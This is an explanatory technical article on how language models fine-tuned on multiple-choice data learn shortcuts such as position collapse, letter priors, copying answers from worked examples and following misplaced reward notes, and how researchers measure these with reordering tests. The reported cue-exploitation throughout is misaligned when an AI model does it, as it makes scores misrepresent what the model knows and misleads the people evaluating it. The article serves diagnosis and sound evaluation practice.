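# Shortcut Learning and Option-Position Collapse in Language Models Fine-Tuned on Noisy Multiple-Choice Data

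## Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, and how reliance on option order is measured

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text, or token, from the text before it. Developers often adapt one to a particular job by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of inputs paired with the outputs they want. Multiple-choice questions are popular for fine-tuning because a computer can mark the answers. But the options always appear in some order, usually with letters beside them, and a model can learn to choose an option by its position, its letter or a surface cue such as length or wording, rather than by its content. In the extreme case, called position collapse, the model answers nearly every question with the same letter.

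Such a rule is a shortcut because it predicts the recorded answer in the training data without using what makes the answer correct. Shortcuts are hard to detect from an ordinary test score, which also reflects knowledge and luck. Researchers have therefore developed several measures based on reordering the options and observing how the model responds.

### One question, from prompt to answer

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, collected questions from Chilean exams for teachers. One of them asks, in substance, how best to check whether Year 2 pupils can read a simple plan of their surroundings. It offers four options:

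- A. have them draw their classroom as a plan
- B. have them explain the symbols on a plan of a city
- C. have them say where places lie on a map in front of them
- D. have them find the coordinates of points on a grid

The answer key gives C. An "option" is one of these candidate answers, and its "position" is its place in the list. Here the third position is labeled C. In most tests each letter always stays with the same position, so a test that only reorders the options cannot distinguish a bias toward the letter from a bias toward the position.

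To turn the question into a training example, a developer writes a prompt and a target. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, used about the plainest prompt possible: an instruction to choose the correct option directly, then the question, the options and the word "Answer". In their basic set-up the target was the letter alone, an answer-only target. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss

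$$L = -\log p(\text{C} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt. If the model gives C a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 (in natural logarithms); at 0.9 it is 0.11. Each training step raises the raw score of C and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability.

The text of option C affects the loss only through the prompt. Training can lower the loss on this question either by teaching the model why the map exercise fits the teaching goal or by simply making it more likely to output C. Which of these happens depends on the rest of the data and on which is easier to learn.

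Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to them, written as the product of two thin matrices. Their corrections had rank 16, so the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. They trained for three passes over the data.

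At test time, researchers usually take the most probable letter as the model's answer. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argued for this approach over the older method of scoring each answer's text separately, because it lets the model compare the options and needs only one pass. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, added together the raw scores of each letter's tokens with and without a leading space. Lelièvre and colleagues instead let the model write its reply and extracted the letter from the text, and they dropped any model that gave an unreadable reply more than 5% of the time.

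The same map question illustrates three more terms. Label noise means that a recorded answer is wrong, as when a clerk miscopies the key and the training file records A. The noise is random if such errors fall evenly on the wrong options and systematic if they follow a pattern. Option shuffling means reordering a question's options and changing the label to match. If the map exercise moves to first place, for example, the target becomes A. A reasoning target contains some written reasoning as well as the answer, such as a sentence on why reading a map comes closer to the goal than drawing one.

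### Three failures that people confuse

The crudest failure is to choose the same letter always or nearly always. The models tested in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) picked the letter shown first about 95% of the time regardless of content, whether the prompt contained zero, five or eight worked examples. The content may still have affected the probabilities. To check, the study presented each item in four rotations, so that every option appeared once in each position, and summed the log-probability of each option's letter across the four. A preference that adds a fixed amount to the log-probability at each position adds the same total to every option, so the option with the largest sum is the one the model prefers based on content.

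A milder failure is to use all the letters but choose some too often. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over scientific literature, reports a system that scored 84% on 50 questions while choosing A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. The sample is small, and the system made only eight errors, so at least 14 of its 22 Ds were correct. The answer key therefore leaned slightly towards D, which makes the excess a little less striking. Still, the letter counts were grounds for suspecting that the system favoured D, which the unremarkable score had not revealed.

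Choi and colleagues turned this count into a number. If $p_k$ is the share of questions whose correct letter is $k$, and $q_k$ the share of questions to which the model answers $k$, their choice divergence is

$$\sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the two sets of shares match and infinite when the model never picks a letter that appears in the answer key. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they measured a value of 0.494 and an accuracy of 52.3%. The letter preference was stronger among the questions the model got wrong, as one would expect if the model relies on it mostly when the content doesn't settle its answer.

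The remaining failure does not show up in letter counts. A model may use A, B, C and D equally often over a whole test and still change its answer to a given question whenever the options move. Accuracy can also stay level, because correct answers gained on some questions offset those lost on others. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, documented this offsetting in Jev, a proprietary model that returns a probability for each candidate it receives. They reversed the order of the options in 1,700 questions, keeping each option's identifier attached to it. Jev 1.14 changed its choice on 409 questions, or 24%, but had a net gain of only seven correct answers. Of the changed answers, 120 went from wrong to right, 113 from right to wrong, and 176 from one wrong option to another.

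### Five measures

A test has $N$ questions with $K$ options each. For question $i$, let $c_i$ be the correct option and $\hat c_i(\pi)$ the option the model chooses when the options appear in order $\pi$. Both refer to the option's content, not its letter, so a model that chooses the map exercise when it is listed as C and again when it is listed as A has not changed its choice. The original order is $\pi_0$, and $\Pi$ is the set of orders that the tester tries.

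**Accuracy by position of the correct answer.** The tester moves the correct option to position $k$ in every question and measures accuracy again:

$$\text{Acc}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat c_i(\pi_i^k) = c_i\},$$

where $\pi_i^k$ is an order of question $i$ with the correct option in position $k$, and the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts one if the statement in braces holds and zero otherwise. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran this test on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and took the gap between the best and worst position. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 2.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without the examples the same two models had gaps of 15.3 and 3.6 points. The gap therefore belongs to a model together with its prompt, and one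 figure does not transfer to another set-up.

**Mean absolute accuracy change.** Xue and colleagues condensed the position-by-position figures into an average distance from the accuracy on the unaltered test, $\text{Acc}_0$:

$$\mu_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left|\text{Acc}_k - \text{Acc}_0\right|.$$

Their fine-tuned Llama 2 7B scored 54.6% on MMLU with the original option order. When every correct answer was moved to A, B, C or D, it scored 65.7%, 45.6%, 58.4% and 47.8% respectively. These scores differ from the original by 11.1, 9.0, 3.8 and 6.8 points, a mean absolute difference of 7.7. The mean for the 13B model was 3.8 points, and it scored highest with the correct answers at B and D, whereas the 7B model did best at A and C. A fine-tuned model can therefore score reasonably well while clearly favoring some option positions, and the favored positions can differ between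 models of the same family.

**Plurality agreement.** Robinson and colleagues asked how often a model returns to its own favourite option across all $K!$ orders of the list:

$$\text{PPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{o}\, \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi} \mathbf{1}\{\hat c_i(\pi) = o\}.$$

Here $o$ runs over the options. The lowest possible value is $1/K$. The measure doesn't depend on correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer under every order scores 100%. In an example from Robinson and colleagues, GPT-3's answer changed with the order. It chose A when A stood for pizza, and chose A again after they reordered the list so that A stood for French beans. On 100 science questions with four options, GPT-2 and two other models scored close to the 25% minimum. Testing every order takes many model runs, because four options have 24 orders, five have 120, and ten have more than 3.6 million,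 so many studies use only a few rotations or random orders.

**Flip rate.** This is the share of questions on which at least one reordering changes the chosen content:

$$\text{Flip} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{some } \pi \in \Pi \text{ has } \hat c_i(\pi) \neq \hat c_i(\pi_0)\}.$$

A question counts as changed if the model's answer differs even once, so the rate can only rise as the tester adds orders. The rate also includes random variation if the model samples its replies. To control for this, Song and colleagues sent each question eight times in the unchanged order and compared the results with those from eight different presentations. Twelve open models built to imitate Jev repeated their choices on 91.9% to 100% of questions when the order stayed the same, but between 23.2% and 64.2% of their initially correct answers became wrong at least once under reordering.

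**Accuracy when every order must be right.** The strictest measure gives credit for a question only if the model finds the correct option in all the orders tried:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbf{1}\{\hat c_i(\pi) = c_i\}.$$

Jev 1.14 answered 860 of the 1,700 questions (about 51%) correctly in the original order and 621 (about 37%) correctly in all eight presentations. Song and colleagues prefer to divide the second count by the first, which gives a retention of 72% and excludes questions the model got wrong in the original order. New failures still appeared in the eighth presentation, so testing more orders would probably have lowered retention further, and results like these mean little unless the number of orders is also reported.

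### A model that always says A

A model that answers A to every question would have 25% accuracy on a four-option test whose correct answers are split equally among A, B, C and D.

Moving every correct answer to A raises accuracy to 100%, a change of 75 points. Moving them all to B, C or D lowers it to zero, a change of 25 points each time. The mean absolute change is $(75 + 25 + 25 + 25)/4 = 37.5$ points. Each option comes first in 6 of the 24 orders, so the model selects each option equally often and plurality agreement is $6/24$, or 25%. Under rotation, where every option moves along one place and the last goes to the front, a different option comes first each time, so the chosen content changes on every question and the flip rate is 100%. The correct option comes first in only one of the four rotations, so the share of questions answered correctly in every rotation is 0%.

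Now compare a model that draws a fresh random letter each time. The figures for both, and for a model that always finds the correct option, follow from arithmetic:

| Measure | Always A | Fresh random guess | Always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original order | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the correct answer at A, B, C, D | 100, 0, 0, 0% | 25% at each | 100% at each |
| Mean absolute change | 37.5 points | 0, apart from sampling error | 0 |
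| Plurality agreement, 24 orders | 25% | about 36% | 100% |
| Flip rate, four rotations | 100% | 98.4% | 0% |
| Every order right, four rotations | 0% | 0.4% | 100% |

On a test with correct answers spread evenly across four options, accuracy cannot distinguish a model that guesses at random from one that always answers A, and adding questions does not help. With 1,000 questions, the random guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points around 25%, and the model that always answers A scores 25%. Accuracy is more misleading on an unbalanced test. If 40% of the correct answers are at A, the model that always answers A scores 40%, which could be mistaken for knowledge.

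The flip rate and the every-order accuracy barely distinguish the collapsed model from the random guesser either. Both metrics penalise answers that change when the options are reordered, and both models' answers do change. Plurality agreement is slightly higher for the random guesser, because in 24 draws chance alone will favour some option slightly. Accuracy by position reveals the collapse, as does a count of the letters chosen, which takes less work.

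Accuracy can also hide reliance on option order when a model scores well above chance. A model that knows the answer to half the questions and answers A to the rest scores 62.5%, as does one that knows half and guesses the rest at random. Moving the correct answers changes the first model's accuracy by a mean of 18.75 points but has no effect on the second's beyond sampling error. A developer who tracks only accuracy during fine-tuning could therefore miss a drift from guessing towards a fixed letter, because the score could hold steady throughout.

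The maximum mean change depends on the number of options, $K$. For a fully collapsed model on a balanced test, the mean change is $2(K-1)/K^2$, which is 37.5 points for four options, 32 for five and 18 for ten. A change of 15 points is therefore close to total collapse on a ten-option test, but on a four-option test it indicates a strong preference for some positions.

### NonsenseQA: questions with no right answer

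When a model answers a real question correctly, there is always some doubt about whether it used knowledge or a cue. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) ruled out knowledge by using meaningless questions. Their test, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 questions, each a string of five to twenty random English words, with four options of one to six random words. They arbitrarily marked one option per question as correct, spreading the correct answers evenly over the four positions. The words don't indicate which option is marked, so a model without access to other cues should score 25%.

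The main cue the study exposed was in the prompt. Before each test question, the models saw five worked examples, also nonsense, with their answers. When Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answer to a fixed position, they did so in both the examples and the test question. In the run for position C, all five examples and every test question have C as their answer, so a model can get full marks by copying the answer from the examples.

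Thirteen open-weight models of up to about 30 billion parameters were tested in the standard format, with lettered options and a letter as the answer. Average accuracy across runs ranged from 40% for Ministral-3-8B to 95% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS referred explicitly to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 67% without mentioning them. Gemma-3-27B used the pattern only occasionally and averaged 44%.

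Nowak and colleagues then replaced the option letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option, which a small text-similarity model matched to the nearest candidate. Average accuracy fell to between 27% and 54%. GPT-OSS dropped from 95% to 54% and Gemma-3-12B from 57% to 29%. Separate tests of each change showed that asking for the full text had a larger effect than removing the letters. Most models ended near chance, but a few stayed clearly above it, so the new format reduces the copying but doesn't eliminate it.

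The study reports conflicting accuracies for the original, unmoved order under the standard format. The appendix gives around 25% for all models, as expected with balanced random answers, but the detailed results list values from 34% to 99%. An accuracy of 99% would require a cue that the study does not describe. The listed averages and differences are consistent with four runs per model, not five, so the column for the original order may contain results from one of the moved runs. The finding that models copy from examples does not depend on that column.

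The moved examples had a sizeable effect on real questions. Nemotron-3-Nano, an Nvidia model, scored 64% on CommonsenseQA in the original order and as much as 94% in one of the moved runs. With dashes and full-text answers, it stayed between 73% and 75%. Across five real benchmarks, this format cut the variance in accuracy between runs to about a third of its previous level on average. The variance barely fell on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test, and some models lost accuracy there. Phi-4, for example, dropped from 58% to 53% in the original order. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their format exposes a preference for positions but does not correct it.

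Agreement between orders is not evidence that a model reads the options if something else in the prompt gives the answer away. In their results, the models looked more consistent in the lettered format on most of the benchmarks, because copying the examples led them to pick the same marked content in each run. Even a model with no knowledge would score 0.6 out of 1 on the consistency measure they used if it failed in the original order and copied in all four moved runs.

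For a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice data, nonsense questions are most useful without the worked examples. Accuracy on the balanced version is then uninformative, because any answering rule, including "always A", has an expected score of 25%. But if the tester moves all the marked answers to one letter, accuracy equals the share of questions for which the model chooses that letter. Running this test once for each of the four letters, or counting the model's replies in a single run, measures its letter prior, which is its preference for a letter regardless of the option beside it.

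## Position and surface cues in the training data

A model can learn shortcuts from training data even when every label is correct. An uneven answer key is the simplest source of a letter prior. If 40% of the correct answers in a file are at B, a model can lower its loss by raising the probability of B on every question. The wording of the options can also give answers away, and so can notes attached to them, such as quality scores.

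### Where the cues come from

Developers increasingly have language models write multiple-choice questions, and these models do not spread the correct answers evenly across the option positions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write questions on five school subjects and on 30 BBC news articles. Five models that accept images wrote questions about pictures. Meta's Llama models favoured A on the school subjects and the pictures. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's models leaned towards B, and Google's Gemini models towards B and C. Nearly all the models put the correct answer at D too rarely.

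Tang and colleagues scored the unevenness by adding up the absolute differences between each position's share of correct answers and 25%. Half of that score is the proportion of correct answers that would have to move to make the answer key even. On the school subjects, the scores ranged from 0.23 for Mistral-7B to 0.69 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so about 12% to 35% of the answers would have to move. On the news questions, Qwen3-30B-Instruct reached 0.89, or about 45%.

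Totals over a file can understate the problem. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.44 across the five subjects, but 0.19 in biology and 1.11 in history. With four positions, a score above 1 requires one position to hold all of the excess, so about 80% of the correct history answers were at one letter. A model fine-tuned on these questions could learn a bias toward a different letter for each subject.

The preference does not come from the printed letters. When Tang and colleagues asked for options without letters, nine of the ten models put the correct answer first more often than before. DeepSeek-Reasoner went from 28.5% to 55.2% and Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 19.9% to 42.3%. The exception was Gemini-2.5-Flash, which put 48.5% of its correct answers third. A person who writes the right answer first and then invents wrong ones would produce a similar skew towards the first position, unless they reordered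 the options afterwards. Annotators who favour a position can also skew the key, but by adding wrong labels, which the next section covers.

Asking for a balanced answer key brought DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini-3-Pro close to an even distribution on the news questions, while smaller models improved less. A weaker cue may remain even when the counts are balanced. Tang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations and predicted the position of the correct answer better than chance from the question alone, before the model had written any options. If position depends on the question, a fine-tuned model might learn the connection. However, some of the signal may come from elsewhere, because the prompt asked for dozens of questions in one reply and the positions of earlier answers were in the model's context. Shuffling the options afterwards (discussed in its own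 section below) would break the connection in either case.

Shuffling the options does not remove cues in their wording. A correct option can need a qualifying word or an extra clause to make it defensible, while a wrong option only has to look plausible. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, looked for words that act as cues in RACE, a collection of reading questions from English exams in China. For each word, they measured how far the share of correct options among those containing it differed from the expected one in four. The words that stood out most were "and", "above", "may", "b", "c", "might" and "objective". "May" and "might" make a claim harder to fault. "Above", "b" and "c" probably come from options such as "all of the above" or "both B and C".

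### Answering without the question

Researchers can measure how much the options reveal about the correct answer by hiding the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They then tested it on questions it had not trained on.

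| Test | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (image also hidden) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Wrong options written by language models seem to make it easier to pick the right answer without seeing the question. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, using wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. Given only the options, the model beat chance by 14 points on MMLU and by 31 on MMLU-Pro. The comparison isn't perfect, because MMLU-Pro also has a different selection of questions. But Chandak and colleagues found the same tendency in a remake of MMLU, where a language model wrote all the questions and options and accuracy from the options alone was 61%.

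Before fine-tuning, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag filtered to make it harder to answer by prompting a model with only the options. Yet fine-tuning took the model to 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. A developer who checks a training file by prompting an existing model can therefore miss cues that a model will learn during fine-tuning.

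A high score on this test can have several causes. Unless the tester shuffles the options first, the score includes any gain from their position. Models can also succeed through legitimate strategies. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that answered without the question and found both shallow and more impressive strategies. In one shallow example, the model chose the only option that did not belong in a kitchen. Rewriting the options to be all of the same kind stopped the model from answering that item correctly.

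*BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that models given the full question did much better on items they could also answer from the options alone. But they did slightly worse on items the toolkit classed as containing shortcuts than on the rest. When a model can answer an item from the options alone, it may therefore often be because the item is easy rather than because the model is using a shortcut.

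A cue in the training data does not prove that a trained model relies on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for reliance by editing cues out of sentences while preserving the meaning, then checking whether the classifier's prediction changed. In the main task, classifiers decided whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of ten cues that predicted the label in the training data, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. On a sentiment task, they found no cue that the classifiers used, either from correlations in the data or from the edits. For a multiple-choice model, the equivalent test is to change an option's length or wording while keeping its meaning, and see whether the model's answer changes.

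### Why a cue can crowd out content

The cross-entropy loss gives a model little reason to learn content from an example that a cue already predicts. Let $z_j$ be the raw score of letter $j$, $p_j$ its probability, and $y$ the recorded label. The derivatives of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq y.$$

This example updates every weight in the model through these numbers, none of which exceeds $1-p_y$ in absolute value. Once the label's probability is near 1, the example has almost no further effect on the weights, whether the model used knowledge or a cue to predict the label.

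Suppose a model would give a question's four options equal raw scores, but a cue adds $s$ to the score of the correct one. The model then assigns the correct option a probability of $e^s/(e^s+3)$.

| Advantage from the cue, $s$ | Probability of the label | $1-p_y$ | Compared with no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7% |
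| 6 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1% |

With an advantage of 4, the example's gradient on the weights that process content is only 7% as large as it would be without the cue. These figures assume plain gradient descent, but many developers use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. This partly restores the step size when the gradients of all examples shrink together. It doesn't restore the balance between examples, so when the cue works on some questions in a file and fails on others, the questions on which it fails still dominate the updates.

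Those questions pull hard. If the cue points to a wrong option with the same advantage of 4, the label's probability is 0.017 and $1-p_y$ is 0.98, about 19 times as large as for a question that the cue fits. A few counterexamples can therefore stop the cue's influence from growing. If the cue points to the right option in a share $r$ of the training questions and otherwise to a random wrong one, the pushes on its advantage cancel out at

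$$s^* = \ln \frac{r(K-1)}{1-r}.$$

For four options, this is 1.1 at a reliability of 50%, 2.2 at 75% and 4.0 at 95%, and it has no limit at 100%. The formula still holds when the model also uses subject knowledge, provided that the evidence from content and the evidence from the cue add up.

How much shortcut learning happens before the model learns any content depends on timing. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found on grammatical tasks that shortcut learning depends on how easy the shortcut is to learn and on the share of counterexamples. Building on this, Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where several shortcuts all gave the right answer, then tested them on questions where only one did. In tasks where the model marks the answer in a passage, the easiest shortcut was to look in the first sentence. Scores on questions this shortcut could solve rose steeply within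 the first several hundred training steps.

In Shinoda and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, one shortcut was to choose the option that shared the most words with the passage and question. Another was to choose an option containing the word most predictive of the correct answer, which was "and" in RACE. The models favoured word overlap at first but relied more on the predictive word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that these models can already detect repeated words, while the link between "and" and the correct answer takes hundreds of steps to show up in the data. The shift indicates that learning one cue first does not always prevent a model from relying more on another later.

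They also found that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the smaller the share of counterexamples needed to equalize performance on the two kinds of question. This fits the arithmetic above, since a model that relies heavily on a cue incurs a large loss whenever the cue fails.

### Three-quarters of the answers at C

According to the formula, if C is correct in 75% of the training questions and the other letters share the rest equally, the letter prior for C should settle at about 2.2. The effect on a test question then depends on its margin, the difference in log-probability between the option that the content favours and its nearest rival. If C is the rival, the model switches to C when the margin is below 2.2 and keeps its original answer when the margin is larger. Accuracy on a balanced test should therefore fall only modestly, with the wrong answers concentrated on C.

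Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU for six passes, once with the original answer positions and once with about 75% of the correct answers at C. The labels were correct in both runs, and the correct answers in the test set were spread evenly across the options. They trained the model with COCONUT, which starts from written reasoning steps (here generated by GPT-4o) and replaces them in stages with internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself.

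Validation accuracy was slightly lower with the skewed key, and the share of errors that chose C rose from roughly 30% to about 70%. If both models had scored 60%, for example, wrong answers of C would have risen from 12% to 28% of all questions. Including the questions where C was correct, the skewed-key model might have chosen C on as many as 53% of all questions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the bias to COCONUT and suggest that gradient descent favours easy features, though they call their account of the causes largely speculative. Both of their MMLU models used COCONUT, so comparing them shows the effect of the skewed answer key but can't isolate the effect of the method. By the arithmetic above, a model trained on answer-only targets should learn much the same prior.

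A cue that always points to the right answer can do far more damage. In a companion experiment on HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions that require combining several facts, a passage before each training question hinted at the answer without stating it. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the passage hinted at the right answer and nearly 0% when it hinted at a wrong one. With no passage, the model scored 13%, compared with slightly over 60% for a model trained without the hints.

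An obvious response to a skewed answer key is to balance it. Wang (2024), in the MIT thesis *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, fine-tuned models with LoRA and found that balancing or enlarging the training set raised test accuracy. She also found that models did best when the training and test data had the same distribution. A test set drawn from the same file as the training set is therefore suspect, because the two will share any skew in the answer key.

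### Notes that point to the correct answer

Fine-tuning data can contain notes unrelated to the question, such as a quality label or a score from a reward model (a model trained to grade answers). In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) tested what happens when such a note always marks the correct option. They used LoRA to fine-tune three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 8,000 CommonsenseQA questions. They put "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside every other, and trained the models to output the correct option's letter.

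When a wrong option carried the high reward at test time, models fine-tuned with reward notes chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions. Models fine-tuned without any notes did so on 12% to 16% in the main comparison, and on up to 32% in other runs. Models trained with "Florp" in place of "Reward" behaved the same way, so the word's meaning hardly mattered during training. Telling two of the models to ignore the notes made almost no difference.

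With the notes removed, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. In one Qwen3 model, the correct letter led a wrong option by an average of 14.1 points of log-probability without notes. Adding a note to that wrong option put it ahead by 18.9 points, a shift of about 33 points that almost no knowledge of the subject could outweigh. Shuffling the options would not have helped, because a note moves with its option.

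Jia and Wu then varied how often the note was right, using multiple-choice versions of arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. Reliance on the note rose steeply at high reliability, with the midpoint of the rise between about 86% and 94%, depending on the model. The formula for $s^*$ has the same shape, since going from 90% to 99% reliability adds slightly more to the cue's advantage than going from 50% to 90%.

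On the arithmetic problems, accuracy with the notes removed was also much lower after training with notes that were always right (32% to 41%) than after training with notes that were right half the time (81% to 87%). On CommonsenseQA, accuracy without the notes stayed high however reliable the training notes had been. One explanation is that the models could already answer commonsense questions but still had to learn to give short answers to the arithmetic problems, and notes that were always right left them little to learn from. Before training, fewer than half of their outputs on the arithmetic problems contained a readable answer. Jia and Wu do not offer a cause, because the two experiments also differed in prompt, learning rate and other settings.

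Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to rely on a cue without losing what it already knew. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examined models fine-tuned on artificial tasks with a planted spurious correlation. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the original task and reduced it on the new one. Fine-tuning had mostly added a small mechanism that exploited the correlation, leaving the original ability in place.

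Training may also strengthen an existing tendency. A Qwen3 model fine-tuned only on general instructions, with no annotated questions, followed the misplaced reward on 59.7% of items. Jia and Wu point out that training on CommonsenseQA without notes may suppress this tendency. If so, part of the gap between their two groups of models would exist because the annotated training removed that suppression. They did not measure the original models' answers before any fine-tuning, which could settle the question.

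Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of ordinary fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, here the correct letter and a wrong one. After ordinary fine-tuning, the option with the misplaced note had the top letter score on 99% of questions. With DPO, this fell to 81% under a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, and to 62% when the penalty was doubled. At the strongest penalty, A had the top score on all 300 questions, with or without notes. This is position collapse, at least in the letter scores, and it meant the test could not measure the note's influence. The original Qwen3 and Llama models also scored A highest on nearly every item, so the collapse probably existed before the training.

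Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, made a broader comparison, though not on multiple-choice questions. They trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters with ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from answers marked as good or bad. They added spurious features to either 10% or 90% of the training examples, and many of these features barely changed accuracy. When the feature was a particular word in the correct answers to questions about a document, ordinary fine-tuning scored 46.6% with 10% of examples affected and 46.9% with 90%. On arithmetic problems with answers restricted to the numbers 1 to 5, its score rose from 53.8% to 64.3%.

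The closest parallel to position collapse was a training set in which the preferred response to document questions was "no answer". Raising its share from 10% to 90% cut accuracy from 46.5% to 10.8% under ordinary fine-tuning, from 30.7% to 20.0% under KTO and from 30.9% to 28.4% under DPO. DPO's smaller drop may partly reflect lighter training, since Shuieh and colleagues trained it for one pass at a learning rate of 0.000003, against three passes at 0.00002 for ordinary fine-tuning. DPO also started from a much lower score than ordinary fine-tuning. The small changes elsewhere are weak evidence that the models ignored the planted features, because accuracy alone would not have revealed the reliance on notes that Jia and Wu found by moving them.

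## What wrong labels teach the model

Real training files also contain wrong answers. The pattern of these errors matters about as much as their number, because training adds up the influence of many questions. Errors with no shared pattern largely cancel out, while consistent errors teach the model a rule.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose 100 training examples test the same piece of knowledge with the same four candidate answers, and 40% of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are chosen at random from the three wrong answers, 60 labels support the right answer and about 13 support each wrong one. The right answer has a clear lead, and it stays ahead until 75% of the labels are wrong, or $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ options.

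Class-dependent noise, in which the wrong label depends on the true one, is more harmful than random noise at the same rate. For example, if a clerk files 40% of login problems under "password", the labels for login problems split 60 to 40. Above 50%, the model learns the wrong answer. Random noise has the same effect on a task with two labels, because there is only one wrong label.

Errors can also depend on the question. Annotators misled by the same sentence will choose the same wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that BERT withstood artificial label noise but lost much more accuracy under realistic noise of this kind.

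Language models used as labellers make consistent errors too. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70B label SemEval, a set of texts sorted by the semantic relationship they express. About half the labels were wrong. The share of errors varied widely between classes, whereas random noise added at a similar rate gave each class roughly the same share. The model's wrong labels also reflected relationships between the classes. Three language models produced similar error patterns, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a label is right.

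### An annotator who marks the first option

Suppose an annotator labels four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over the positions. On a random 40% of the questions, the annotator marks option A without reading it, and on the rest marks the correct option. A quarter of the careless marks are right by chance, so a model that always picks the correct option matches the recorded label on 60 + 10 = 70% of questions. A model that always picks A matches on 40 + 15 = 55%, since A is also correct on a quarter of the carefully labeled questions.

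| Rule | Matches the label, original order | Matches the label, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct option | 70% | 70% |
| Always A | 55% | 25% |
| Choose the smallest, if the options were sorted by size | 55% | 55% |

Shuffling the options removes the position cue, because each label moves with the option the annotator marked, but the 30% of labels that are wrong stay wrong. If the options were numbers sorted from smallest to largest, the model can now learn to pick the smallest number instead of the first option, and this surface cue is as strong as the old one. Shuffling also balances the answer letters, so developers should count them beforehand, when the 55% of answers at A are still visible.

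A model that knew every answer would match more labels by following the content than by always choosing A, but a weaker model might not. If its best guess from the content is right on a share $a$ of questions and otherwise spread evenly over the wrong options, it matches the recorded label on a share $0.1 + 0.6a$ of questions. This exceeds the 55% from always choosing A only when $a$ is above 75%. With random noise that makes the same 30% of labels wrong, always choosing A matches only 25%, so following the content is better once $a$ exceeds 25%, as with clean labels.

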